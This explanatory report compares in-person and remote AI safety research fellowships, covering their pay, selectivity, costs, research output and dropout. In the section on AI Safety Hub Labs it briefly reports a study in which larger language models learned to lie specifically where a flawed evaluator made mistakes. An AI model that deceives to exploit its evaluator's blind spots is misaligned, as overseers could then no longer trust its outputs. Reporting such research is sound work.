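# In-person and remote formats for AI safety research fellowships

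## The programs and how their formats differ

AI safety research fellowships are short programs that bring newcomers into research on the risks of advanced AI. Each participant works on one project for roughly two to five months, alone or in a small team, under a mentor, an experienced researcher who meets with them regularly and steers the work. Each round's participants form a cohort. In an in-person program, the cohort works in the same office for all or most of the round, while in a remote program, participants meet and work online. Full-time participants work about 40 hours a week, and part-time participants work roughly 5 to 20. The format affects who can take part, how much research they finish, and which contacts and jobs they come away with.

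Organizers want different things from these programs. LASR Labs, in London, wants a research product and requires every team to write a paper, which the organizers also present as a credential, "evidence that you can do research." The Center on Long-Term Risk expects many fellows in its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* to spend the summer mainly learning and testing whether the work suits them. AI Safety Camp describes itself as "primarily a learning-by-doing training program." Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* emphasizes contacts, offering a desk in a Berkeley research center with more than 300 visitors a week and help finding a job afterwards. These aims affect what counts as success. Someone who learns in eight weeks that research is not for them has had a useful test of fit, but that summer would count as a failure if success were measured by published papers.

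### Four programs with an office

LASR (London AI Safety Research) Labs runs its next round from January 11 to April 9, 2027. Participants work full-time at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared by several AI safety organizations. In "week 0," they critique a few existing research projects and then say which proposed projects they want to join. LASR sorts them into teams of three or four, and each team has twelve weeks to write and submit one paper with its supervisor.

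MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) gives each fellow an independent project instead. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the Winter 2027 round lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, in Berkeley or London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and get unstuck. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan halfway through and give a talk at the end.

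MATS allows remote participation only as an exception. Staff decide case by case, mostly on the mentor's preference, and strongly encourage fellows to attend in person. MATS reserves the remote option for "exceptional candidates" in its announcement of the round. It had sounded less strict a few months earlier, when it advertised the Summer 2026 round as taking place in "Berkeley, London, or remotely, depending on mentor preference." Fellows who receive a 6- to 12-month extension can spend it at home if their mentor agrees.

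MATS has also changed its pay and length within a year. The Summer 2026 round paid $15,000 for 12 weeks, a new autumn 2026 round lasted 10 weeks, and the Winter 2027 round pays $19,200 for 12 weeks. Results from older cohorts therefore come from a somewhat different program.

Constellation, which runs the Berkeley center, also runs Astra. The current round is full-time and runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. A host organization proposes projects to the fellow, who chooses one with a mentor. Fellows based in the UK can work from LISA, and Constellation will consider remote arrangements "in rare cases." Constellation applies the same rule to Astra's strategy and governance stream.

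The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale in the long-term future. Its 2026 summer fellowship had a default start date of June 29 and lasted eight weeks, during which each fellow worked on their own project under a mentor. CLR's stated exceptions are the most generous of the four programs. It preferred fellows to work in London, but it was willing to discuss remote work with anyone who would find travel inconvenient, and it was open to part-time participation.

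### Two programs online

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote by design. Kairos runs it in rounds of about three months. The Spring 2026 round, from February 16 to May 16, offered more than 130 projects. Mentors propose the projects, pick their own mentees and, under SPAR's terms, give 2 to 10 hours a week. The round ends with an online Demo Day of posters, talks and a career fair.

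In January 2026, SPAR invited mentees on its home page to commit 5 to 40 hours a week. An earlier version of the site listed 5 to 20, and the organizers still described 5 to 20 as typical when they announced the same spring round. The upper limit has doubled, but most projects probably stay within the old range.

AI Safety Camp also runs online. For its 11th edition, from January to April 2026, it listed 27 public projects and asked every team member to work 10 hours a week and attend a weekly meeting. The 2024 edition asked for at least 5 hours a week. A project lead with an idea and some research experience proposes each project, chooses the team and guides its work. The camp does not assign each team a senior outside mentor. The subjects range more widely than at other programs. The list in AI Safety Camp (2025) includes studies of the inner workings of language models, a YouTube channel,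 and a model of how countries might reach a treaty to pause AI.

| Program and round | Place | Length | Hours a week | Pay | Team structure | Cohort size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, January 2027 | London | 13 weeks | Full-time | £15,000, plus food and flights | Teams of 3–4 with a supervisor | No figure given |
| MATS, Winter 2027 | Berkeley or London; remote case by case | 12 weeks | 40; 20 by exception | $19,200, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | Individual projects with a mentor | No current figure; 60 in summer 2023 |
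| Astra (Constellation), September 2026 | Berkeley; LISA for UK-based fellows; remote in rare cases | About 5 months | Full-time | $8,400 a month | Fellow paired with a mentor | No figure given |
| CLR (Center on Long-Term Risk), summer 2026 | London preferred; remote by arrangement | 8 weeks | Full-time; part-time by exception | £4,925 a month, plus travel costs | Individual projects with a mentor | No figure given |
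| SPAR, Spring 2026 | Online | 3 months | 5–40, typically 5–20 | None under its 2025 terms | Mentees on a mentor's project | 309 in Fall 2025 |
| AI Safety Camp, January 2026 | Online | 14 weeks | 10 | Small stipends if funds allow | Teams, usually of 3–5, under a project lead | Roughly 80–135 (estimate) |

SPAR said in 2025 that it paid neither mentors nor mentees, though it funded computing for some projects. AI Safety Camp's organizers hoped to give $1,500 to each lead and $1,000 to each team member who said it would help, if they raised enough money.

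The data on cohort size is even patchier. The SPAR figure comes from Kairos, which counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in 55 countries. The camp's organizers spoke of supporting more than 150 people when budgeting for 40 projects. The estimate in the table multiplies the 27 projects on the site by the usual team size. MATS has clearly grown since 2023, as its own count of past fellows rose from 446 to 631 between its announcements for Summer 2026 and Winter 2027.

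### Five choices under one label

The programs in the table fall into two groups. Four have an office and pay a living wage for full-time work. The other two run online, mostly part-time, and pay little or nothing. The groups differ in at least five ways: location, hours, pay, selectivity, and whether people work alone or in teams. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of working in person or remotely.

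The difference in working hours alone could produce a large gap in finished research. A LASR round lasts 13 weeks and an AI Safety Camp round lasts 14. But a LASR team of four, working 40 hours a week each, has nearly 2,000 hours for its paper after week 0, while a camp team of four has about 560. If the LASR papers turn out better, the shared office is only one possible explanation, and perhaps not the most likely.

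The programs also select applicants differently. Astra applicants go through a screening, a coding test, work tests and an interview. CLR's process included a research test of about eight hours, for which it paid £350. At SPAR and AI Safety Camp, the person running each project chooses the participants, so standards vary by project, and SPAR does not require research experience. Team structure does not depend on whether a program is in person or remote. LASR, in London, and AI Safety Camp, online, both form teams, while MATS and CLR give people their own projects.

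Several programs have combined the five choices differently, which shows that they can be made independently. The clearest case is MATS in the summer of 2023, which Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) describe in a retrospective. In a remote Training Phase from June 5 to June 30, 69 scholars, as MATS then called its fellows, worked through the Alignment 201 course in discussion groups and studied material their mentors assigned. Some mentors filtered their scholars again at the end of June. Sixty people went on to the Research Phase, which lasted until September 1, with 50 working in person and 10 remotely. The remote participants had come through the same demanding admissions process as everyone else.

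Around a quarter of the scholars attended none of the Training Phase's four online discussion groups, and only about 15% attended all four. Rocket and colleagues attribute this to many mentors having set their own reading and some having told scholars to give the course low priority, so the online format may not explain the low attendance.

Current rules allow other combinations. A SPAR mentee who commits 40 hours a week is remote and full-time. A MATS fellow with heavy outside duties may drop to 20 hours a week, with a proportional cut in stipend, and still come to the office. However, MATS warns that people who need a J-1 visa, the American exchange-visitor visa, can participate part-time only remotely or from the UK.

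AI Safety Camp has come closest to changing only the location. When it invited project proposals for 2025, it pointed out that participants could make the online program in-person by applying to live at the EA Hotel, a residence in Blackpool, England, for all or part of the round. A team that did so would have lived together while keeping the same lead, project and part-time hours.

Even a program with both in-person and remote fellows does not allow a fair comparison of the two formats, because it does not assign fellows to them at random. Under MATS's current terms, a fellow is more likely to be remote if the mentor prefers it or if family obligations make travel hard, and either circumstance could itself affect the research.

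### Selection effects, counterfactuals and missing answers

Three ideas from statistics explain why a program's headline figures can mislead. A selection effect is a difference in results caused by who was admitted rather than by the program. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the program. Non-response bias is the distortion in a survey's results when respondents differ from people who don't respond.

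An invented example shows how the first two work together. Suppose that, without a program, strong applicants have a 50% chance of finding an AI safety job within a year and other applicants have a 10% chance. Two programs admit 100 people each, and both raise everyone's chance by ten percentage points. The selective program takes 90 strong applicants and 10 others, and raises the number who find jobs from 46 to 56. The open program takes 20 strong applicants and 80 others, and raises the number from 18 to 28. Each program produces ten extra researchers, but the selective one can advertise a success rate of 56% and the open one only 28%. If the selective program has an office and the open one runs online, people will credit the office for a difference caused by admissions.

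If the open program measured its result with a voluntary survey, 21 of its 28 alumni with jobs might reply, but only 18 of the 72 without. The organizers would then report a success rate of 54% (21 of 39), almost level with the selective program. The actual rate would still be 28%, and the survey would overstate it because alumni with jobs were more likely to reply.

It is harder to learn what participants would have done without a program, since organizers can only ask them to imagine it. MATS asked its 2023 scholars what they would otherwise have done that summer, and allowed more than one answer. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% that they might have studied on their own, and 41% that they might have worked at a technology company. For many, the alternative to MATS already included some preparation for the field. One scholar would have done the same internship with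 the same mentor remotely, and expected that to be "a much worse environment." Few comparisons change so little besides location, but this one rests on one person's guess.

MATS also asked scholars, in an optional question, how usefully they would have spent the summer without the program. Only 17 of the 60 people in the Research Phase answered. Nine said "somewhat less usefully" and eight said "much less usefully," so every reply favored the program. These answers are weak evidence about the other 43, since scholars who regretted coming had less reason than most to fill in an extra form.

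## Who can take part, and what it costs

### Three months away

LASR and MATS send offers in November for rounds that start in January. Successful applicants have about two months to negotiate leave or resign, pause a degree, get a visa, and find someone to take over any caring duties.

The programs cover most of the direct costs. MATS houses its fellows for free, so they can put the stipend toward rent or a mortgage at home, though some will owe tax on it. MATS also pays for a J-1 visa for fellows who need one. LASR Labs participants have to pay for a room in London out of their £15,000 stipend.

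Visas can still rule people out. LASR helps participants apply under a British exchange scheme. MATS arranges J-1 visas for Berkeley but offers no visa support for London. It suggests London to fellows who have trouble getting into the United States, but this helps only those who can already work in Britain or get a visa on their own. Anyone else needs a mentor who will supervise them remotely.

A stipend doesn't guarantee that fellows can return to their old jobs, and free housing in Berkeley does little for a parent who can't be away for three months. Mid-career professionals also give up more by leaving their jobs, with no guarantee of one in AI safety afterwards. The essay *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships designed for entry-level people fail these professionals, who could learn the AI safety side from perhaps a week's reading and a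 weekend workshop. If that is right, a three-month fellowship is longer than many of them need.

### Evenings and weekends

A remote, part-time program lets participants keep their job, home and immigration status, but it takes up their free time. AI Safety Camp takes ten hours a week, or 140 hours over a round, and someone with a full-time job and small children may find those hours no easier to free up than three months abroad.

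Participants can mostly choose their own working hours, but meetings have to be at a set time that won't suit everyone. A winter call at 6 p.m. in London is at 10 a.m. in California and 11:30 p.m. in Delhi.

The lack of pay excludes a different group. AI Safety Camp argues that stipends free young researchers from taking side jobs, but the $1,000 it hopes to give team members is about $7 an hour. A recent graduate with no savings and no dependants may find it easier to afford MATS, which pays $40 an hour and houses its fellows, than an unpaid remote project. The remote programs are easiest for people who already have a secure income and free evenings.

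### TARA's Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a 14-week, part-time program for people who can't pause a career or degree or leave their families for months. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports on the first round, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025.

TARA participants met in person in their own city every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00, so they did not have to relocate. The teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, joined online. Outside the project phase, participants also studied alone for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week, which means they spent about two-thirds of their program time together in a room.

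TARA was also more a course than a research fellowship. After a one-hour lecture, participants programmed in pairs, working through material from ARENA, a five-week, full-time course in AI safety engineering. TARA covered about one day of ARENA material per week. The full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so the organizers left out some of it, including reinforcement learning. Participants spent the last three weeks on a project of their own. The organizers present TARA as preparation for programs such as MATS and LASR, and don't expect it to replace them.

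The organisers chose 21 people from 46 applicants on written applications alone. Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars (AUD) and got AUD 165 back for attending at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completing a project. Nineteen of the 21 (90%) finished. The bond, the weekly meetings and the participants' own motivation could each explain that rate, and one round isn't enough to separate their effects. On average, the 19 estimated a 41.8% chance that they would have completed the ARENA curriculum alone, which suggests that they valued the structure, but the figure is still a guess.

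The participants' main complaint about the teaching was the pairing. The organizers changed the pairs every week and sometimes matched people of very different ability. Fifteen of the 19 participants finished more motivated to work in AI safety, and one finished less motivated. TARA later advertised that 89% were more motivated, although 15 of 19 is 79%. It also advertised that 94% would recommend the program, which looks like the average rating of 9.43 out of 10 turned into a percentage.

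When the organizers wrote their retrospective, one participant had an offer from a research program and three had found part-time AI safety roles. A year later, TARA reported that 9 of the 15 graduates it had tracked (60%) had secured a fellowship or a job in the field. If none of the other four graduates did, the share is 47% of all 19. That is still a good result for such a short course, though some of these people would probably have entered the field without it.

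The round cost AUD 18,880, or AUD 899 per participant (about US$590). The cost was low partly because some of the work was unpaid. Yanni Kyriacos's planned budget, in *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, covered teaching assistants, computing, food and rooms, but not organizers. The organizers volunteered or were paid from other grants, and two local organizations lent the venues for free. Hiring one half-time organizer for four months, at half the full-time rate of US$7,000 a month in AI Safety Camp's budget, would have added about US$670 per participant and more than doubled the cost.

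The remote format is still cheap. Kyriacos estimated that flying in and housing participants would have multiplied the budget by 5 to 10. After a reader praised the program's low cost, one of the organizers noted the unpaid labor and estimated the format's lasting cost advantage over in-person fellowships at 5 to 15 times.

### Who gets in

Among the programs with published figures, MATS is the hardest to enter. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three rounds earlier. Of those applicants, 108 (about 5%) accepted an offer, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26% of applicants had applied in an earlier round. LASR uses a skills assessment and an interview, but its call for the 2027 round gives no acceptance rate.

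SPAR is easier to enter but still selective. Applicants can apply to several projects at once. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects in fall 2025 got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. With 309 mentees in that round, these rates imply roughly 900 to 2,400 applicants. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five.

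AI Safety Camp accepts most of the people who apply. For its 2024 edition, it received 222 applications to join teams and had about 150 participants. Dividing those totals gives an acceptance rate of 68%, but some of the participants were project leads, who apply separately, so the rate for team members was probably closer to 55%.

Gavin Leech, an alumnus of the camp who co-founded the consultancy Arb Research, has argued that such differences make it unfair to compare the camp directly with MATS. By Leech's recollection, the camp admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018, and MATS about 3% in 2023. Rejection is hard on applicants, especially those who doubt that they belong in the field and want someone's permission to try. Leech concluded that some program should accept roughly 80% of the people who are seriously interested.

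This is a good argument for open admission, but not for online programs in particular. The 2018 camp met in person, while SPAR, which is fully remote, turns most applicants away.

### What organizers pay per participant

MATS used to estimate that each scholar cost about $35,000, including the stipend, housing, office, food and travel but not staff time. Kidd, who co-directs the program, was still using that figure when raising money for summer 2025. It is probably too low now, since the current stipend and computing allowance alone total $43,200.

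AI Safety Camp's funding appeal for its 2025 edition gave two budgets, the larger of which was $313,000 for 40 project leads and 120 team members.

| Cost per participant | MATS | AI Safety Camp, larger 2025 budget | TARA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $19,200 (Winter 2027) | About $1,160 | None |
| Housing | Provided; no separate figure | None | None |
| Office | Provided; no separate figure | None | Lent for free |
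| Staff | Not in the total below | About $790 | Paid teaching assistant; organizers unpaid or paid from other grants |
| Total | About $35,000 before staff (2024–25) | About $1,960 | About $590 |

Comparing MATS with the camp requires adding the staff costs missing from the MATS figure. MATS had eight full-time staff when it ran two rounds of 60 scholars a year. At the camp's rate of $7,000 a month each, they would have cost about $5,600 per scholar, bringing the total to nearly $41,000 per scholar, or 21 times the camp's figure. But a MATS scholar worked about 400 hours in a ten-week round, while a camp participant works about 140. MATS therefore cost around $100 per hour of participants' work, about seven times the camp's $14.

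Pay accounts for much of the remaining difference in cost. A participant would earn $5,600 for 140 hours of work at MATS's current rate, and the camp budgeted about a fifth of that. Its participants cover the rest by working for little or no pay.

A £230,010 grant for LASR Labs' fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives a rougher estimate. LASR produced five papers in 2024 with teams of three or four, or 15 to 20 participants in total. If the grant paid for one such year, it provided between £11,500 and £15,300 per participant. LASR's current stipend would use up nearly all of that, leaving little for office space, travel or staff, so the grant probably covered only part of the cost.

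A remote team would need as much money for computing as an in-person team running the same experiments. MATS allows $24,000 per fellow for computing, and Open Philanthropy gave $2.3 million for research expenses in the MATS winter 2024–25 cohort.

### AI Safety Camp's funding crisis

AI Safety Camp nearly closed in 2024 despite its low costs. Some of its earlier grants had come from money linked to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the camp froze $255,000 in case creditors claimed it back. The frozen money would have paid three staff for a year. One left, and the other two ran the 2024 edition as volunteers. They had $99,000 for participants' stipends, but nothing for their own pay or for another edition.

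The organizers' appeal to donors rested partly on the online format, which requires no spending on venues or plane tickets. Project leads also interview their own teammates, a task that had previously taken up more of the organizers' time than any other. The smaller of the two budgets was $58,000, or about $390 per person for a cohort of 150. It would have paid two organizers for four months to start the program, but would not have covered continuous support for teams once their projects were under way.

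According to the organizers, an evaluator for two funds that had considered the camp was not very interested in most of its projects. A low cost per participant would not overcome this objection, because even a cheap project is poor value to a funder who expects nothing from it. The organizers also admitted that working as volunteers had limited how carefully they could vet proposals. Others have defended the camp by estimating its cost per new researcher, which depends on what alumni do later.

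AI Safety Camp raised just enough for a reduced 2025 edition. The organizers expected about $61,000, including savings, to be enough for 25 projects in 2026, but they now ask for up to $126,000 for the basic costs of the following edition. The new figure includes up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. It is probably closer to the cost of a lasting program than the 2026 budget, which the organizers drew up after going without pay.

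### Mentor time

A remote program doesn't have to pay for desks or beds, so it could in principle grow very large, but mentors' time still limits its size. If each of 100 extra participants needs an hour a week with an experienced researcher, the program has to find 100 hours a week, whether they meet in an office or on a video call. A remote program can recruit mentors who live far from London or Berkeley, which helps, but SPAR's mentors still often have more strong applicants than places.

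MATS has hit the same limit despite having far more money. Its *Summer 2025* lists 57 mentors for 98 fellows, and the summer 2026 round had about 100 mentors for a slightly larger cohort.

AI Safety Camp avoids the shortage because it can draw its project leads from a much larger pool, but participants get less experienced guidance.

TARA needs fewer teachers per participant because everyone studies the same material. In 2026, each teacher was to guide about 26 participants in two cities. TARA's *One week left* (2026) offers teachers AUD 80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, which at that ratio comes to AUD 560 per participant over 14 weeks. *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes* reports about 75 acceptances across six cities for the first round of 2026, more than three times the original cohort. TARA's organizers believe they could eventually train more than 1,000 people a year. With two rounds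 a year, that would take about 20 teachers, whereas giving 1,000 people their own research projects at MATS's ratio would take several hundred mentors.

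## Research output and dropout

Working hours account for much of the difference in output, apart from any effect of location. A LASR team has about 3.4 times as many hours for its paper as an AI Safety Camp team of the same size. A one-hour weekly call raises the ratio to about 3.7, because it takes up a tenth of a part-time participant's working week but only a fortieth of a full-time participant's.

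In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS reports that most scholars who stayed on had only begun to build momentum during the full-time, ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. The extension gave them four more months, bringing each scholar's total to roughly 1,060 hours, compared with about 140 for an AI Safety Camp participant. A part-time team that wants to finish a paper within the round therefore needs a small project or a head start from its mentor.

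### From AI Safety Hub Labs to LASR

LASR Labs grew out of AI Safety Hub Labs, whose 2023 participants worked unpaid because the organizers lacked funding. In that program, 22 people worked in five teams, each under a more senior researcher, for 12 weeks, part-time or full-time. One team trained language models with an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, and found that larger models learned to lie specifically where the evaluator made those mistakes. Another wrote a mathematical definition of collusion between learning agents and designed three ways to reduce it in a simple game. A third studied how further training changes which features a language model relies on, but used no model larger than GPT-2 Large, which was small by 2023 standards.

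When AI Safety Hub wrote up the round, workshops had accepted three of the five papers and the other two were still under review. According to LASR Labs, four of the five teams eventually had papers accepted at workshops or conferences. In 2024, with participants now paid and working full-time in London, all five teams got papers into workshops at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

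One extra acceptance could easily be chance, and pay and hours changed along with the name. AI Safety Hub's account doesn't mention where the 2023 teams worked, so location may not have changed. With a good supervisor and an organization managing the project, unpaid and sometimes part-time work was enough for the 2023 teams to reach workshop standard.

Workshop acceptance is not a very high standard. Workshops are side events at a conference, where researchers often present short papers or unfinished work, and they usually accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does. Once every team gets into one, acceptance can't show further improvement. LASR Labs has since reported that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort, apparently for the main conference. Those papers were probably better than the earlier ones, even though the acceptance rate fell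 from five out of five, because the main conference rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions.

LASR doesn't say how many papers the spring 2025 cohort wrote. These figures include no results for 2026 because LASR published them while its winter 2026 teams were still working.

### Six weeks in Prague

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and law with AI safety mentors. Its three-month summer fellowship in 2023 had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Fellows worked remotely for the first half, then spent six weeks together in Prague, where PIBBSS provided an office and housing. The 2022 program had no such residency.

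The organizers, Nora and Dusan, write in *Retrospective* that they were considerably more excited about the research than they had been the year before. They believe the Prague residency contributed significantly to it. They also credit their own closer attention to output and three new written reports with helping to improve the results. In the reports, fellows set out their goal, their plan, how the project might fail and what they had done so far. The 2023 fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average than the 2022 fellows, which could explain much of the improvement even without the residency.

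Every fellow worked both remotely and in the office, so one could in principle compare each person's output in the two settings. One fellow found the office "highly conducive to my productivity" and did most of the writing for a paper of more than 70 pages there. But people tend to write up their work in the second half of a project wherever they are. Even with the residency, one of the 18 fellows submitted no written work.

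### Three places, one MATS cohort

The 2024 MATS extension came closer to a side-by-side comparison. Of its 36 full-time scholars, about 45% signed up to work at the LISA office in London, 11% at an office in Berkeley and about 45% remotely. The remote scholars mainly cited visas and personal circumstances. Neither is a strong indicator of research ability, so the groups may have been more alike than participants in two separate programs would be.

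About 75% of the scholars published a paper, a blog post or code. MATS did not break this figure down by location. It also gives two versions of its figure for peer-reviewed papers. In one, 57% of the scholars who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 15 people. In the other, 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be about 21.

A breakdown by location would also have needed attendance records. Of the scholars who signed up for LISA, 58% worked there regularly, 25% came less often and 17% rarely or never came. Comparing "London" with "remote" would have put many people who mostly worked elsewhere into the office group.

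### What remote teams publish

SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, have accepted some of these papers, but SPAR doesn't say how many.

A rough calculation suggests that SPAR does not lag behind LASR in papers per hour of work. Kairos counted 80 projects and 309 mentees in fall 2025, although SPAR advertised more than 90 projects for that round's Demo Day. If just over half of the 80 led to a paper, there were nearly eight mentees per paper. At 5 to 20 hours a week for 13 weeks, that is about 500 to 2,000 hours per paper. A LASR team of three or four works 1,560 to 2,080 hours. SPAR's apparent efficiency may come from a looser standard for what counts as a paper, since any team can post a preprint without review, while LASR's 2024 figure counts only accepted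 papers.

AI Safety Camp has the longest record. Its funding appeal lists 74 teams and 251 participants over eight editions, but does not give the share of teams that finished. Its online teams have produced at least some strong research. One from the fifth edition wrote *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which ICML accepted in 2022. The paper shows that an AI system can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. Results can also take years, so a count taken on the last day of a round can miss them. A team at the first camp, in 2018, began a paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2021.

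AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned an evaluation from Arb Research, hoping it would compare the impact of their online and in-person editions. Arb's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* doesn't include that comparison. Arb tracked 101 participants, all from the online fourth to sixth editions, partly to avoid differences due to location. Twenty-one had published nothing in the field before the camp and published something afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. This figure doesn't measure how much participants finished at the camp.

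Arb also declined to judge the quality of the research. A sound paper may do little for safety, or may help developers build more powerful systems, so the number of accepted papers from LASR or the camp doesn't measure how much their research helped safety.

### Ideas in a shared room

For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), independent researcher Charlie Steiner interviewed a sample of the camp's participants and mentors. They tended to think they would prefer to work remotely, though Steiner had expected them to care about meeting in person. However, they hadn't tried both formats, and people who sign up for an online program are more likely than most to be comfortable online. Steiner acknowledged that the preference might be specific to machine learning projects, but recommended that all kinds of teams try collaborating remotely.

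Remmelt Ellen, who coordinated the camp, replied that engineering teams might suit the online edition while conceptual research might go better through "spontaneous chats and flip-chart scribbles at a physical retreat." Ellen expected the research itself to account for about 35% of the value of future in-person editions, compared with the 15% Steiner had estimated for the camp. However, the next in-person edition was to center on past participants and reviewers with some experience leading research, so location would not have been the only difference.

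Experiments on idea generation give Ellen's suggestion some support. In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, Brucks and Levav (2022) randomly assigned 602 people, in pairs, to work in the same room or over video. Each pair had five minutes to think of new uses for an everyday product. Pairs in the same room produced 16.8 ideas on average, and pairs on video produced 14.7. A field experiment with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries also found that pairs on video produced fewer ideas. But pairs on video were no worse at choosing which idea to pursue. Random assignment makes this better evidence than anything the fellowships have published, although an hour or less of brainstorming is very different from three months of research.

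*Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) compares research teams using data on 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications. It measures whether later work cited a paper without citing the earlier research it built on, a sign that the paper had changed the field's direction. About 28% of papers by teams in one place met this test, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometers apart. Members of distant teams were also less likely to conceive the research together and more likely to share technical tasks late in a project. The scientists were not randomly assigned to teams, so part of the gap may reflect which projects people choose to do at a distance.

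Both studies suggest that distance does the most harm when people are working out what to do. At SPAR and AI Safety Camp, a mentor or project lead has usually done much of that before the team first meets, so their teams may lose less by working online than PIBBSS or CLR fellows, who often develop their own question. If the studies are right, a remote program that can fund a few weeks in person should probably schedule them near the start. PIBBSS held an opening retreat of four or five days, but its six weeks in Prague came at the end.

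### Who drops out

Few programs publish a dropout rate, and the available figures measure different things. The figure for the largest remote group comes from a course, an online AI safety seminar run in summer 2021 by EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group in England. Participants met weekly for discussions in groups of about five. The seminar accepted 168 people, of whom around 120 (71%) attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. The other 29% didn't all drop out, since missing two of the seven discussions put a participant below that threshold.

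*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, an organizer's essay, reports the worst dropout figure, with 298 sign-ups and about 15 participants. The organizer blames a disorganized start that came two weeks late. Most people who signed up never began, so the figure shows that sign-ups can far exceed participation, but it isn't comparable to dropout from a program already running.

| Program and round | Format | Number counted | Published result |
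|---|---|---|---|
| MATS extension, 2024 | Full-time; about 45% remote | 36 scholars | None left early |
| TARA, 2025 | Part-time; in person on Saturdays | 21 participants | 19 finished |
| PIBBSS, 2023 | First half remote, second half in Prague | 18 fellows | One submitted no written work; no dropout figure |
| LASR Labs, 2024 | Full-time; in person | 5 teams | All five had papers accepted; no figure for individuals |
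| EA Cambridge seminar, 2021 | Part-time; online | 168 accepted | About 120 attended at least 75% of discussions |
| SPAR | Mostly part-time; online | 309 mentees in fall 2025 | No dropout figure |
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | Part-time; online | 159 participants | No dropout figure |

The MATS result shows that researchers can work remotely without dropping out. But these scholars had already completed a full round, won their mentors' endorsement and secured funding for four more months, so they were about as committed as participants get. Their results are weak evidence of whether newcomers who take part in the evenings would stay.

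Counting teams instead of people can hide individual dropouts. If one member of a LASR team left, the other two or three could still submit the paper, and the team would count as a success. The same is true of SPAR and AI Safety Camp projects. Linsefors reports in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* that the camp's 2024 edition had its largest cohort so far and its smallest staff, two people, but doesn't say how many participants stayed to the end.

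SPAR's first round, at Berkeley in spring 2023, had 38 participants on about a dozen projects. The organizers spent little time on oversight once the work had begun, and SPAR later acknowledged that this made it harder to notice which projects were going off track.

Some departures are good outcomes. Steiner spoke to people who learned at AI Safety Camp that the research didn't suit them. A useful dropout figure would count these people separately from participants who wanted to continue but ran out of time.

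### Keeping people in

Part-time participants have other work, and when an exam or a deadline comes up, ten hours of voluntary research are the easiest thing to cut. AI Safety Camp describes its stipends as a "commitment device." For its tenth edition, in 2025, it gave project leads first priority for stipends and team members in low-income countries second. Paying the rest would have taken up to $78,000, which it didn't have. Comparing how many paid and unpaid members stayed would have given some idea of whether stipends reduce dropout, though the groups also differed in other ways.

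Remote programs are also easier to leave. A fellow who has moved to Berkeley and taken leave from a job would lose a stipend and a place to live by quitting, while an online participant can stop joining the calls. TARA's refundable bond gives participants a small financial reason to stay, but a bond large enough to match the in-person fellow's losses would shut out the people remote programs are supposed to reach.

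Weak accountability is easier to fix. In the EA Cambridge seminar, some groups thrived, but others lost all their members. The organizers thought poor matching and difficulty rescheduling across time zones contributed. In a group of five, two absences can spoil a discussion and give the other three less reason to come the next week. EA Cambridge had emailed participants a form for dropping out after the first week, but the organizers felt they should have followed up more actively when people missed sessions. For the next round, they planned to move people out of failing groups, let participants join another group in weeks when they couldn't attend their own, and have backup facilitators ready.

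Research programs have tried other ways to keep participants on track. PIBBSS required three reports, and LASR relies on teammates to hold one another accountable. One year, SPAR awarded $7,000 in prizes at its closing Demo Day. MATS offered every scholar a research manager during its 2024 extension, and many found the help with planning and motivation very useful. But some feedback was that managers should be more proactive so that scholars didn't "fall through the cracks," and should do more to connect remote scholars.

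None of these programs reports comparing its participants with a similar group that went without its method. But reports, deadlines and regular check-ins all work online, so a remote program could adopt them without renting an office, though they take staff time. If AI Safety Camp's two organizers had called each of their 159 participants for 15 minutes a month in 2024, the calls would have taken about 40 hours a month, a full working week for one organizer. Weekly 15-minute calls with only the leads of the 29 advertised projects would have taken just over seven hours a week, and a lead would probably know if someone had stopped turning up.

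## Contacts, jobs and staying in the field

Reports, deadlines and check-ins all work over video, but a remote program has more trouble reproducing informal conversation over meals. In May and June 2026, ARENA ran its five-week course at LISA, the London office where LASR's teams work. Participants repeatedly told the organizers that they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners, and they rated the value of being at LISA at 9.4 out of 10. By the end, six of the 26 participants were in hiring processes for AI safety jobs, and two of those processes came directly from being in the building. Four participants said the office had become crowded enough to hurt their concentration.

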